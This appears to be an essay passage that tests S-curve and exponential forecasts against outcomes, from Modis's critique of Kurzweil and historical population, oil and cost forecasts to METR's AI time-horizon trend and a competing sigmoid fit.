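The shares cluster around 10%, but Modis chose the dates. He places oil's knee in the early 1930s because cars had replaced almost all horses by then. An exponential fitted the data well until 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20% of its ceiling, so he could have defended a date two decades later.

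The factor of 14 also depends on counting all the oil ever produced. Annual production rose only about fourfold from the early 1930s to its peak in 1970. The S-curve didn't hold either. Annual production should dwindle near the ceiling of a cumulative curve, but fracking more than doubled American output between 2011 and 2023.

Modis assumed the timing of the ceiling for transistors. He constrained his curve to flatten by the late 2020s, partly because Gordon Moore expected only three more generations of chips. Three doublings would multiply the transistor count by eight, but Modis expected somewhat less because growth would slow on the way. He mentions that in 1995 Moore had expected five more generations.

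### Two ceilings for one population

The ceiling Modis finds for world population depends heavily on which years he fits. A logistic curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 follows the data very closely and levels off near 10 billion. Later in the same chapter, he fits a curve to the years 0 to 2000 that levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700.

Modis gives the larger ceiling, 1.75 trillion people, an uncertainty of up to 75% at 90% confidence. The bottom of that range is about 440 billion, still 44 times the other ceiling. This uncertainty covers noise in the data but not the choice of period. The long series has only one reading every fifty years, too few to show the slowdown of the late twentieth century. Modis also describes the long curve as 23% complete, which can't be right, since six billion people are about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.

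The same knee can therefore be followed by very different amounts of growth. World population was about 1.2 billion in 1850, so it had room to grow about eightfold if the ceiling is 10 billion and nearly 1,500-fold if the ceiling is 1.75 trillion. (For the lower ceiling, Modis's share of 8% implies a little more growth, probably because his curve starts from a fixed base population instead of zero.)

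Modis suggests that both curves might be right. The present S-curve could level off near 10 billion, and others could follow. He cites a calculation by the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support about a trillion people. If so, the near ceiling applies only to the current S-curve in a series, and Kurzweil says the same about each computing paradigm.

The lower estimate has held up well as a forecast. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) refits the curve to population data since 1950 and gets 9.0 billion for 2040, close to the 9.17 billion he quotes from the US Census Bureau. Population is a favourable case because, on his curve, it passed its inflection point in 1997.

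### How the dated forecasts turned out

Modis wrote in 2012 that the rush to the internet was over for the time being. He put the American ceiling at 72% of the population, which he said had already been reached, and expected the European Union to stay close to 67%. In the rest of the world, he expected use to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He accepted that Africa, China and India would eventually go much higher, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

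All these ceilings were much too low. The World Bank's *Internet users for the United States* gives 94.7% for 2024. The UN telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 76% of the world's people are online, up from the 60% its *Statistics* page gives for 2020. The United States and the European Union have about a tenth of the world's population. If nine-tenths of their people were online in 2020, then about 57% of people elsewhere were online that year, and about 74% are now.

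The lull did not happen either. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) reports from ITU data that the world share was 15% in 2005 and passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019. The share grew by about 2.5 percentage points a year both before and after 2009. Modis was right that the number of users had stopped growing exponentially, but he went wrong by fitting a ceiling to the data when he could have used the known one, 100% of people.

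Modis criticises Kurzweil's statistics on the American economy with good reason. Kurzweil had drawn US gross domestic product (GDP) as an exponential and relied on a high correlation. Modis points out that two straight lines, one nearly flat and one nearly vertical, are perfectly correlated. He compared the fits by chi-squared, a measure of total misfit, and got 1,112 for a logistic curve and 3,250 for an exponential. A logistic curve can always fit at least as well, because it has one more adjustable number and becomes an exponential if its ceiling is high enough, but a gap this large suggests that growth had slowed.

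Modis's forecast did worse than the fit it was based on. He expected the rate of growth to keep falling from 2013, close to the midpoint of his S-curve. The economy grew by about 2% that year. On a logistic curve with its midpoint in 2013, growth would have declined to about 1.6% by 2024, but it was nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024. Growth has been slower since 2013, as he expected, averaging about 2.5% compared with well over 3% in the second half of the twentieth century, but it hasn't kept falling as his curve required.

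Transistor counts are harder to judge because Intel has published few of them since. Graphics chips can be used instead. The largest in 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, about eleven times as many. That exceeds Modis's limit of eightfold growth, though doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold increase. Each half of the two-piece B200 has only 30% more transistors than the H100. The number on a single piece may therefore flatten in the late 2020s, as Modis expected, but at a higher level.

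His best forecast was about AIDS. In an earlier book, he fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths by the mid-1990s. The data to 1995 followed the curve closely, while many other forecasters had expected far worse. AIDS already caused roughly 1% of deaths in 1988, so its growth was near the inflection point.

Modis takes this as evidence that society unconsciously limits threats, even without effective medicine. His other example is car accidents, which killed about 24 Americans per 100,000 each year for some sixty years from the mid-1920s, despite enormous changes in cars and roads. But the rate has since fallen to about half that level. Modis attributes the early part of the fall to people flying instead of driving, but Americans now drive much more than they did in 1980, so safer cars and roads must account for most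 of it. Engineers and lawmakers can therefore change a level that has looked like a natural limit for sixty years.

### The milestones that both sides use

Modis bases his forecast for technology as a whole on a list of turning points in the history of the universe. He gathered 302 events from timelines such as the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledges the weaknesses of his sources, which include a list without dates from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list of Modis's own guesses, and an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class.

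Kurzweil used the same data. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, notes that four charts near the start of Kurzweil's 2005 book present them in different ways. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* calls the data the "Kurzweil – Modis" time series. *The Singularity in Big History* reports that some scholars see a path to a singularity in the data, others see a bounded logistic curve, and others see no pattern at all.

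To turn dates into an amount of change, Modis defines the importance of a milestone as

importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone

He treats all 28 as equally important. The change a milestone introduces is then simply one divided by the gap to the next, so if milestones come twice as often, each brings twice as much change. These are the last seven:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next, in years | Previous gap divided by this one |
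|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, Greek city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 2.5 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 1.1 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 2.9 |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 2.6 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 2.5 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 1.1 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | not yet known | |

Modis fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the growth rate of a logistic. The two fit the data about equally well except at the most recent value, the 45-year gap, where the exponential predicts more change than the data show. In 2012 he called this discrepancy and the logistic's slightly better fit "weak arguments" for the logistic. They are very weak, because the ratio of one gap to the next had also dropped to 1.1 around the fall of Rome, and afterwards the gaps went back to shrinking by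 a factor of more than two. The last gap also depends on dating the internet to 1995. If the final milestone were the first message on the Arpanet in 1969 or the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, the gap would be about 20 years and the slowdown would disappear.

The two curves diverge when Modis extends them. On the logistic curve, the next milestones fall in 2033, 2078 and 2146. On the exponential curve, they fall in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they come every six days, and change becomes infinite less than a year later. Modis calls this curve exponential because change grows by a constant factor from one milestone to the next. But the intervals between milestones also shrink, so in calendar time the growth is hyperbolic.

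The milestones' failure to appear was good evidence against using the list to predict a date for the Singularity. It was also evidence against Kurzweil's 2001 estimate that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. It had no bearing on whether the price of computing would keep falling.

### The forecast for 2033 and the arrival of AI

Modis has updated this forecast several times. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), he pointed out that three milestones were overdue on the exponential trend and suggested that the one due in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In the later paper on entropy, he counted five overdue milestones and kept the dates 2033 and 2078.

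In his 2025 paper, Modis now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He expects the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the one after that around 2085–2092.

The logistic forecast was more accurate than the exponential one. Starting from the internet in 1995, the logistic predicted a gap of 38 years to the next milestone and the exponential predicted 14. By Modis's judgement, the actual gap was 28 years, so the logistic was wrong by 10 years and the exponential by 14. The exponential also predicted four more milestones that nobody has seen. But the outcome casts some doubt on the claim that change has peaked. By Modis's measure, the internet milestone brought about 60% more change than the one before it, while the logistic curve had predicted less than 20%.

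Modis's estimate of when change peaks has moved later. The 2012 chapter puts the peak in the mid-1990s, at the latest milestone on its list. The 2025 paper puts it roughly three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI, which is again the latest milestone. S-curves fitted before growth slows tend to place the inflection point near the present, so finding the peak near the end of the data both times is weak evidence that a peak has occurred.

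The new paper doesn't have better data either. Of its 128 events, 25 came from ChatGPT, and Modis then checked and edited them. Another 25 come from a list he compiled with a colleague. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested one or two additions each. The new paper dates the domestication of fire to 700,000 years ago, while the older list has 325,000. According to Modis, the six milestones from the Renaissance onwards largely determine the forecast, so this difference matters little. But six data points are very few for fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers.

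### Do recent events only look more important?

At the end of the 2012 chapter, Modis raises a doubt that threatens his own argument as well as Kurzweil's. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he admits that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. He later wrote that the book's editor had objected vehemently to the passage.

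If people list a tenth as many events per year when they look ten times further back, they will list as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on for each tenfold step. Modis's list closely fits this pattern, with 3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 3 and 3 milestones in the tenfold steps from 100 years ago to just under 10 billion years ago. His method may have added to the regularity, because he grouped the events in time intervals that grow longer towards the past.

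A list made in this way in 1500 would have shown milestones crowding towards 1500. Modis's list therefore can't be used to measure the acceleration, let alone to tell when it will end. This doesn't prove that the acceleration is an illusion, since technology really has changed faster in the last two centuries than in the Middle Ages.

Modis answered the doubt in 2025 by arguing that events of the highest importance don't fade from memory, and that his forecast depends mainly on the period since the Renaissance, which is too short for people to have forgotten a great milestone. This is a reasonable reply about forgetting, but it doesn't address the opposite error of overrating recent events. His 28-year gap depends on his judgment in 2025, two years after the date he gives, that AI ranks with the printing press. He may well be right, but choosing 2012 or 2035 instead would have changed his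 curve's dates for everything that follows.

### Kurzweil's and Vinge's replies

The publisher printed two short replies with Modis's chapter. In one, Kurzweil accuses Modis of attacking a straw man. He writes that his own law of accelerating returns covers only information technology, so GDP, car accidents, AIDS, population and nuclear power are irrelevant. He also considers the number of internet users irrelevant, because "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate", and says the number of transistors on a chip describes only one paradigm.

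Kurzweil is right that Modis never fits an S-curve to the amount of computing a dollar buys. This is the largest gap in Modis's chapter, since Kurzweil's case rests on that measure. Kurzweil is less fair about the other examples. Modis took GDP and internet use from charts in Kurzweil's book, so it was reasonable to check them. Kurzweil also claims that growth in computing per dollar was speeding up, but his later figures contradict this.

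Modis wrote that Singularitarians measure intelligence by the speed of calculation. Kurzweil answers that software improves too and quotes the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production-planning problem. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. The example shows that results can keep improving even when hardware doesn't, though one well-chosen problem can't establish how fast software improves in general.

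Kurzweil says physics leaves room for computing to improve by a further factor of trillions, about as much as it has improved already. If so, computers changed the world when they were at about a trillionth of their ceiling. Under Modis's rule this can't happen, but he offers no evidence about computing that would rule it out.

In his reply, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, asks the more useful question of what level of computing and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. Modis doesn't estimate that level. He says only that growth by a factor of up to 14 would "fall short of becoming alarming". World population has grown about sevenfold since 1850, and few people would call the change since then minor. The factor also turned out to be far too small for the computation used to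 train leading systems, the quantity that mattered most to AI. That computation grew by a factor of tens of millions between AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, and GPT-4 in 2023.

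## How have past forecasts of continued growth and of saturation fared?

Most of the near ceilings Modis forecast proved too low, but he is only one forecaster. People have been fitting curves to growth for more than a century, and enough time has passed to check many of their forecasts. Some forecast a ceiling that growth later passed, while others extended a trend to levels it has not reached.

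### Ceilings that growth passed

In 1920 the American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US census figures from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197.27 million people. The curve did very well for thirty years, giving about 149 million for 1950, when the census counted 151 million. Project Rhea's *Failure of the models* attributes the later departure from the curve to the post-war baby boom. The population passed the ceiling in the late 1960s and now exceeds 340 million.

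Pearl and Reed were right that US population growth was slowing. If the population had continued to grow by 21% a decade, as it did from 1900 to 1910, it would have reached about 197 million by 1950. But they were wrong about where the population would level off. Their curve put the inflection point in 1914, just after their last census, and so put the ceiling at about twice the population at the time. Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in their simulations.

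Oil forecasters had an advantage over Pearl and Reed, because the amount of oil in the ground is certainly finite. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and, as Sandberg and colleagues report, that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970, but fracking later raised it well above that level. World production kept rising and is now more than a quarter higher than in 2000. Hubbert had assumed the world could extract about 1,250 billion barrels in total, but it has already extracted more.

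Many analysts have since predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, and Sandberg and colleagues note that these predictions failed fairly consistently despite plenty of data. Knowing that oil is finite did not help much, because the forecast depends on how much of it companies can extract at a profit, and that amount rises when prices go up or drilling improves.

Epidemic forecasters made the same kind of error over a much shorter period. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. Confirmed cases passed that number the same month and had passed ten times that number by the following year.

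The International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly projected in its *World Energy Outlook* that annual solar installation would stay near its latest level, but it rose year after year, from about 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2017 to about 600 in 2024. In his 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the projections with actual installation. The IEA's main scenario assumes that governments add no major new policies, and the agency says it isn't a forecast, but many readers used it as one.

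Alexander finds a similar pattern in the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where the birth rate is falling steadily, each new projection shows the fall slowing almost immediately. In South Korea, for example, women had 1.24 children on average in 2015, and the UN expected a gradual recovery. By 2023 the figure was 0.72. It has risen slightly since, so the decline may have ended, but years later than the UN expected.

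Solar power's growth has also been overestimated. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared an IEA scenario with a simple extension of the growth trend. The IEA scenario, which assumed a high share of renewables, had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, while the trend had solar supplying 20% of all energy by 2027. Solar panels generated about 7% of electricity in 2024, and their share has been doubling roughly every three years, so they could reach 16% about twenty years earlier than in the IEA scenario. But electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar won't come close to supplying 20% of all energy by 2027. Farmer and Lafond presented the extrapolation as a rough comparison without good error estimates.

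### Growth that fell short of its trend

The best-known case of growth extrapolated too far concerns world population. In *Doomsday* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it continued to grow as it had for two thousand years. They reasoned that people cooperate to overcome limits on their numbers, so a larger population can grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that they fitted the equation

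dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

to 24 population estimates from the years 0 to 1958. N is the population, a is a constant, and the best value of k was about 1. The growth is therefore hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Solving the equation with their values gives

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The table compares this formula with UN estimates.

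| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

In early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The actual number is about 8.3 billion.

The forecast looked accurate for more than thirty years. The follow-up articles listed by the management scientist Stuart Umpleby include "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, but by then the growth rate had already been falling for years. In the formula, the growth rate rises with the population, from 1.6% a year in 1965 to 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000.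 The failure of the trend was visible in the growth rate in the 1970s, about twenty years before the population fell behind the formula.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure of von Foerster's formula to its lack of any limit on resources. The formula does lack one, but shortage didn't cause the slowdown, since food supply per person rose while birth rates fell. People chose to have fewer children as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception became widely available. Neither the formula nor a calculation of the Earth's food supply would have included those choices.

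Von Foerster didn't take the date literally either. *Time* reported in 1960 that he did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity, and Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* says he supposedly chose the exact day because it was his birthday.

The airspeed record shows that an unbroken trend can stop. In 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h, and in 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 spy plane reached 3,530 km/h, which is still the record for a jet aircraft. Between those flights the record doubled about every seventeen years. At that pace it would now be about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Alexander counts three or four generations of technology behind the rise, each of which replaced the last when it reached its limits. He attributes the end to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop another generation.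 Higher speeds were physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, launched from a bomber, had exceeded 7,200 km/h in 1967. But satellites could take many of the pictures that spy planes had taken, and few customers had any other reason to fly so fast.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, extrapolated the growth of science to show that it could not continue at the same pace. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he estimated that science had been doubling every ten to fifteen years and had grown by about five orders of magnitude. Two more orders of magnitude would require two scientists for every person. At those rates, science would grow a hundredfold in 66 to 100 years, so Price concluded that growth at this pace would end in less than a century.

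Price has so far been right about resources. The United States spent about 2.8% of its GDP on research and development in 1964 and spends about 3.5% now. The number of scientific papers still doubles roughly every seventeen years, partly because China and other countries have greatly expanded their research. Price compared the number of scientists with a population they could not outnumber, so his argument didn't depend on fitting an S-curve. He could work out the latest possible date for the slowdown from this comparison, but not how much earlier it would come.

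### Tests on many technologies at once

Individual cases can illustrate either error, so they can't establish which is more common. To find out, researchers have to apply the same method to many series, including forgotten ones.

*Technological Forecasting*, a 1998 paper by Meade and Islam, identifies 29 growth-curve models that other researchers had recommended and divides them into three classes by the timing of their inflection point. Using simulated data, Meade and Islam found it easier to identify the right class than the best model. Averaging the forecasts of several models tended to beat the individual forecasts. These results therefore support combining forecasts from several curves rather than picking the best-fitting curve and reporting its ceiling.

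*Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) applied 17 models to 25 series of telephone ownership in 15 countries and measured their errors over the last 10 or 11 years of data. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001) reviewed this and other research and concluded that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that a forecast with a fixed ceiling, estimated from the data, is hard to beat. A method can beat its rivals and still be inaccurate, so this doesn't mean that early data can determine a ceiling.

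A newer test found that S-curves sometimes fail badly. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) used counts of research papers on each technology to compare three-year forecasts from S-curves, a neural network and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent changes. The S-curves were usually about as accurate as ARIMA, but for a minority of emerging technologies their percentage errors were about a hundred times larger. Forecasters are most likely to want a ceiling for young technologies like these.

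The largest tests concern costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means pretending to stand at some past date, making a forecast from the data available then and comparing it with what happened. They did this for every possible date with six formulas. The two most important were:

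- a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year
- Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues explain that the two performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially, so each doubling of production took about the same time and the two laws made nearly the same prediction. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirmed that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

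They measured each error on a logarithmic scale and found that its square root grew by about 2.5 percentage points for each year of the forecast. For example, using data up to 2009, they predicted that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The likely error is therefore a factor of two after eleven years and more than five after twenty-one.

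Farmer and Lafond then worked out in more detail how errors grow. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. Each forecast used only the latest six years of costs. They assumed that a technology has a constant average rate of progress, to which every year adds a random shock that later years do not reverse. Under this assumption, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

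τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate as in a random walk. The second arises because the forecaster doesn't know the true rate of progress, and an error in the rate does more damage every year.

With five yearly changes, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is therefore about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. A longer history shrinks the second term, and Farmer and Lafond found that errors did fall as they used up to sixteen yearly changes. The actual squared errors were about twice what this simple version predicts, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. After they allowed for this, the formula matched the real errors closely at nearly every horizon.

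They applied the full formula to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year. The table extends their calculation to other horizons. The actual price should be within the typical error of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Expected price, as share of today's | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 61% | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | 37% | factor of 2.1 |
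| 20 | 14% | factor of 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.7% | factor of 10 |
| 100 | 0.005% | factor of 60 |

The last two rows go far beyond anything Farmer and Lafond tested. The method has held up reasonably well over shorter periods. From a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013, the formula gives 27 cents for 2024, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents per watt in 2024. The price fell further than forecast but stayed inside the range, which was wide enough to include a price increase.

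In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert judgments with trend models for six energy technologies, including nuclear, wind and solar power. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), they found that the models came closer to the costs observed in 2019, though both methods had mostly underestimated progress.

If progress in most technologies leveled off soon after a forecaster extended their trends, these tests would show actual costs well above the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to eleven years. In longer forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had enough data to test this. Their results are therefore evidence against steady progress usually stopping within a decade, and weak evidence that it slows after that.

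### Why the famous cases mislead

Moore's law is famous because it lasted. If 1,000 technologies start to improve exponentially and each has an 80% chance of completing every doubling it begins, about 107 will still be improving after ten doublings and about a dozen after twenty. Each of that dozen still has an 80% chance of completing its next doubling and about an 11% chance of completing ten more. But someone who studies only those technologies sees twenty successes out of twenty for each one, and would naturally expect another.

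The best-known failures are also not a representative sample. People retell von Foerster's forecast because its prediction of an infinite population on a Friday the 13th is absurd, and the peak-oil forecasts because there were so many of them. Few people retell forecasts of saturation that came true, such as Hubbert's of a peak in American oil production around 1970 or Modis's for AIDS deaths. Alexander's list of mistaken S-curves can't be used to estimate how often forecasts of saturation fail, because his essay argues against placing the ceiling too early and lists only forecasts that made that error.

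Counting correct forecasts doesn't show who can predict when growth will stop. Suppose something grows for thirty years and then stops. An analyst who predicts every year that growth is about to stop will be right once in thirty forecasts, while one who always predicts another year of growth will be right 29 times. The second has a far better record but no better idea of when growth will stop. The repeated failures of peak-oil analysts and the IEA therefore show mainly that growth lasted a long time and that they kept making the same prediction.

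The best protection against hindsight is to choose the cases before knowing how they turn out. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* does this in its lists of coming breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges those forecasts to be poor. The assessment suggests watching instead for technologies that improve rapidly, as integrated circuits did for decades. This may well work better, but its main examples are again technologies already known to have improved for decades.

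Hindcasting reduces selection bias because researchers test every possible starting date, but they still have to choose the technologies. Nagy and colleagues included only those with at least ten years of continuous data, which leaves out any that failed early. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the whole period, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. This was sensible for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which ones would keep improving. The filter could have removed a technology that improved for ten years and then got worse.

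Their sample of 53 technologies is also narrow. About three-quarters are chemicals or metals, and many of those series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book and end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the chemical industry's costs. Farmer and Lafond found that their results hardly changed when they removed a random half of the technologies, but this check can't reveal the effect of technologies or years missing from the data.

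### A few doublings and dozens

These tests mostly concern small changes. The typical technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample became about 7% cheaper each year, so its cost halved about every ten years, and even a twenty-year forecast covered only two halvings. For changes of that size, extending a steady trend works fairly well if the forecaster allows for an error of a factor of two or three. Individual trends can still break within that range. World population has not yet doubled twice since 1960, but von Foerster's formula is now wrong by a factor of about 200.

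There is very little evidence of exponential growth lasting for dozens of doublings. Only five of the 53 technologies improved faster than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The cost of a transistor halved about 27 times in 38 years, and that of computer memory about 24 times in 37 years. None of the others reached 20 halvings. Transistors and memory chips both depend on shrinking the same kind of circuit on silicon, so they are closer to one success than two. Science took centuries to grow by Price's five orders of magnitude, or about seventeen doublings.

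Kurzweil's ceilings require far more doublings, with 116 between an H100 and his hot one-kilogram computer. Applying Farmer and Lafond's formula to the transistor data gives a typical error of only about 12 doublings in a forecast of 100. The error is this small because Farmer and Lafond assume that the average rate of progress never changes. Their formula includes no ceiling, so it can't give the probability of reaching one.

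## Do the AI measurements of 2019 to 2026 show a slowdown?

Few technologies have grown through dozens of doublings, so past forecasts are a weak guide to AI. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of flattening in AI's own record. The measure they use most is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Others have since fitted the same data with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, or with a sigmoid that is already past its inflection point.

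### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR collects software tasks, from looking up a fact to projects that take more than a day, and times recruited engineers as they attempt them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks that METR used for most of 2026. Typically about four people attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

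For each system, METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The time the AI system takes is not part of the formula. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. If β is 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A system with a one-hour horizon then completes a third of two-hour tasks and 80% of fifteen-minute tasks.

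The table gives some of METR's estimates. OpenAI makes the GPT systems and Anthropic makes the Claude systems. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, but the table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate it.

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | a few seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
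| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The newest estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or nearly a year of growth at the recent pace.

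That pace depends partly on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR revised its task set and added longer tasks (METR 2026). Horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on the old set, and every 89 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so some of the change comes from the tasks. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3-fold a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

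Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both without METR's assumption that the human times are exact. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope. The check couldn't account for the possibility that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the human times for long tasks would be too short, and the slope would be wrong too.

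### The case for a slowdown

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the fullest statistical case that growth is slowing. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers took METR's horizons for 15 systems that had each led the field, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. METR had written that a sigmoid fitted to its data had an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and got an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

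They compared the curves by averaging the squared gaps, in minutes, between each curve and METR's estimate for each system. This mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to, which favours curves with more adjustable numbers, and that they and METR fitted their curves in different ways, which makes the comparison unfair. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they only want to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They later turned the preprint into a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and the disclaimer about forecasting.

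### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons in minutes. This choice determines which systems most influence the fit. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds when METR's estimate is 2 seconds. The curve is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error is only 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by 10% has a squared error of about 260, nearly 3,000 times as large. With logarithms, the squared error for GPT-2 is instead almost 600 times as large as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

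A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems. The exponential's mean squared error of 340 means a total squared error of about 5,100 across the 15 systems, and a single miss of 71 minutes could account for all of it.

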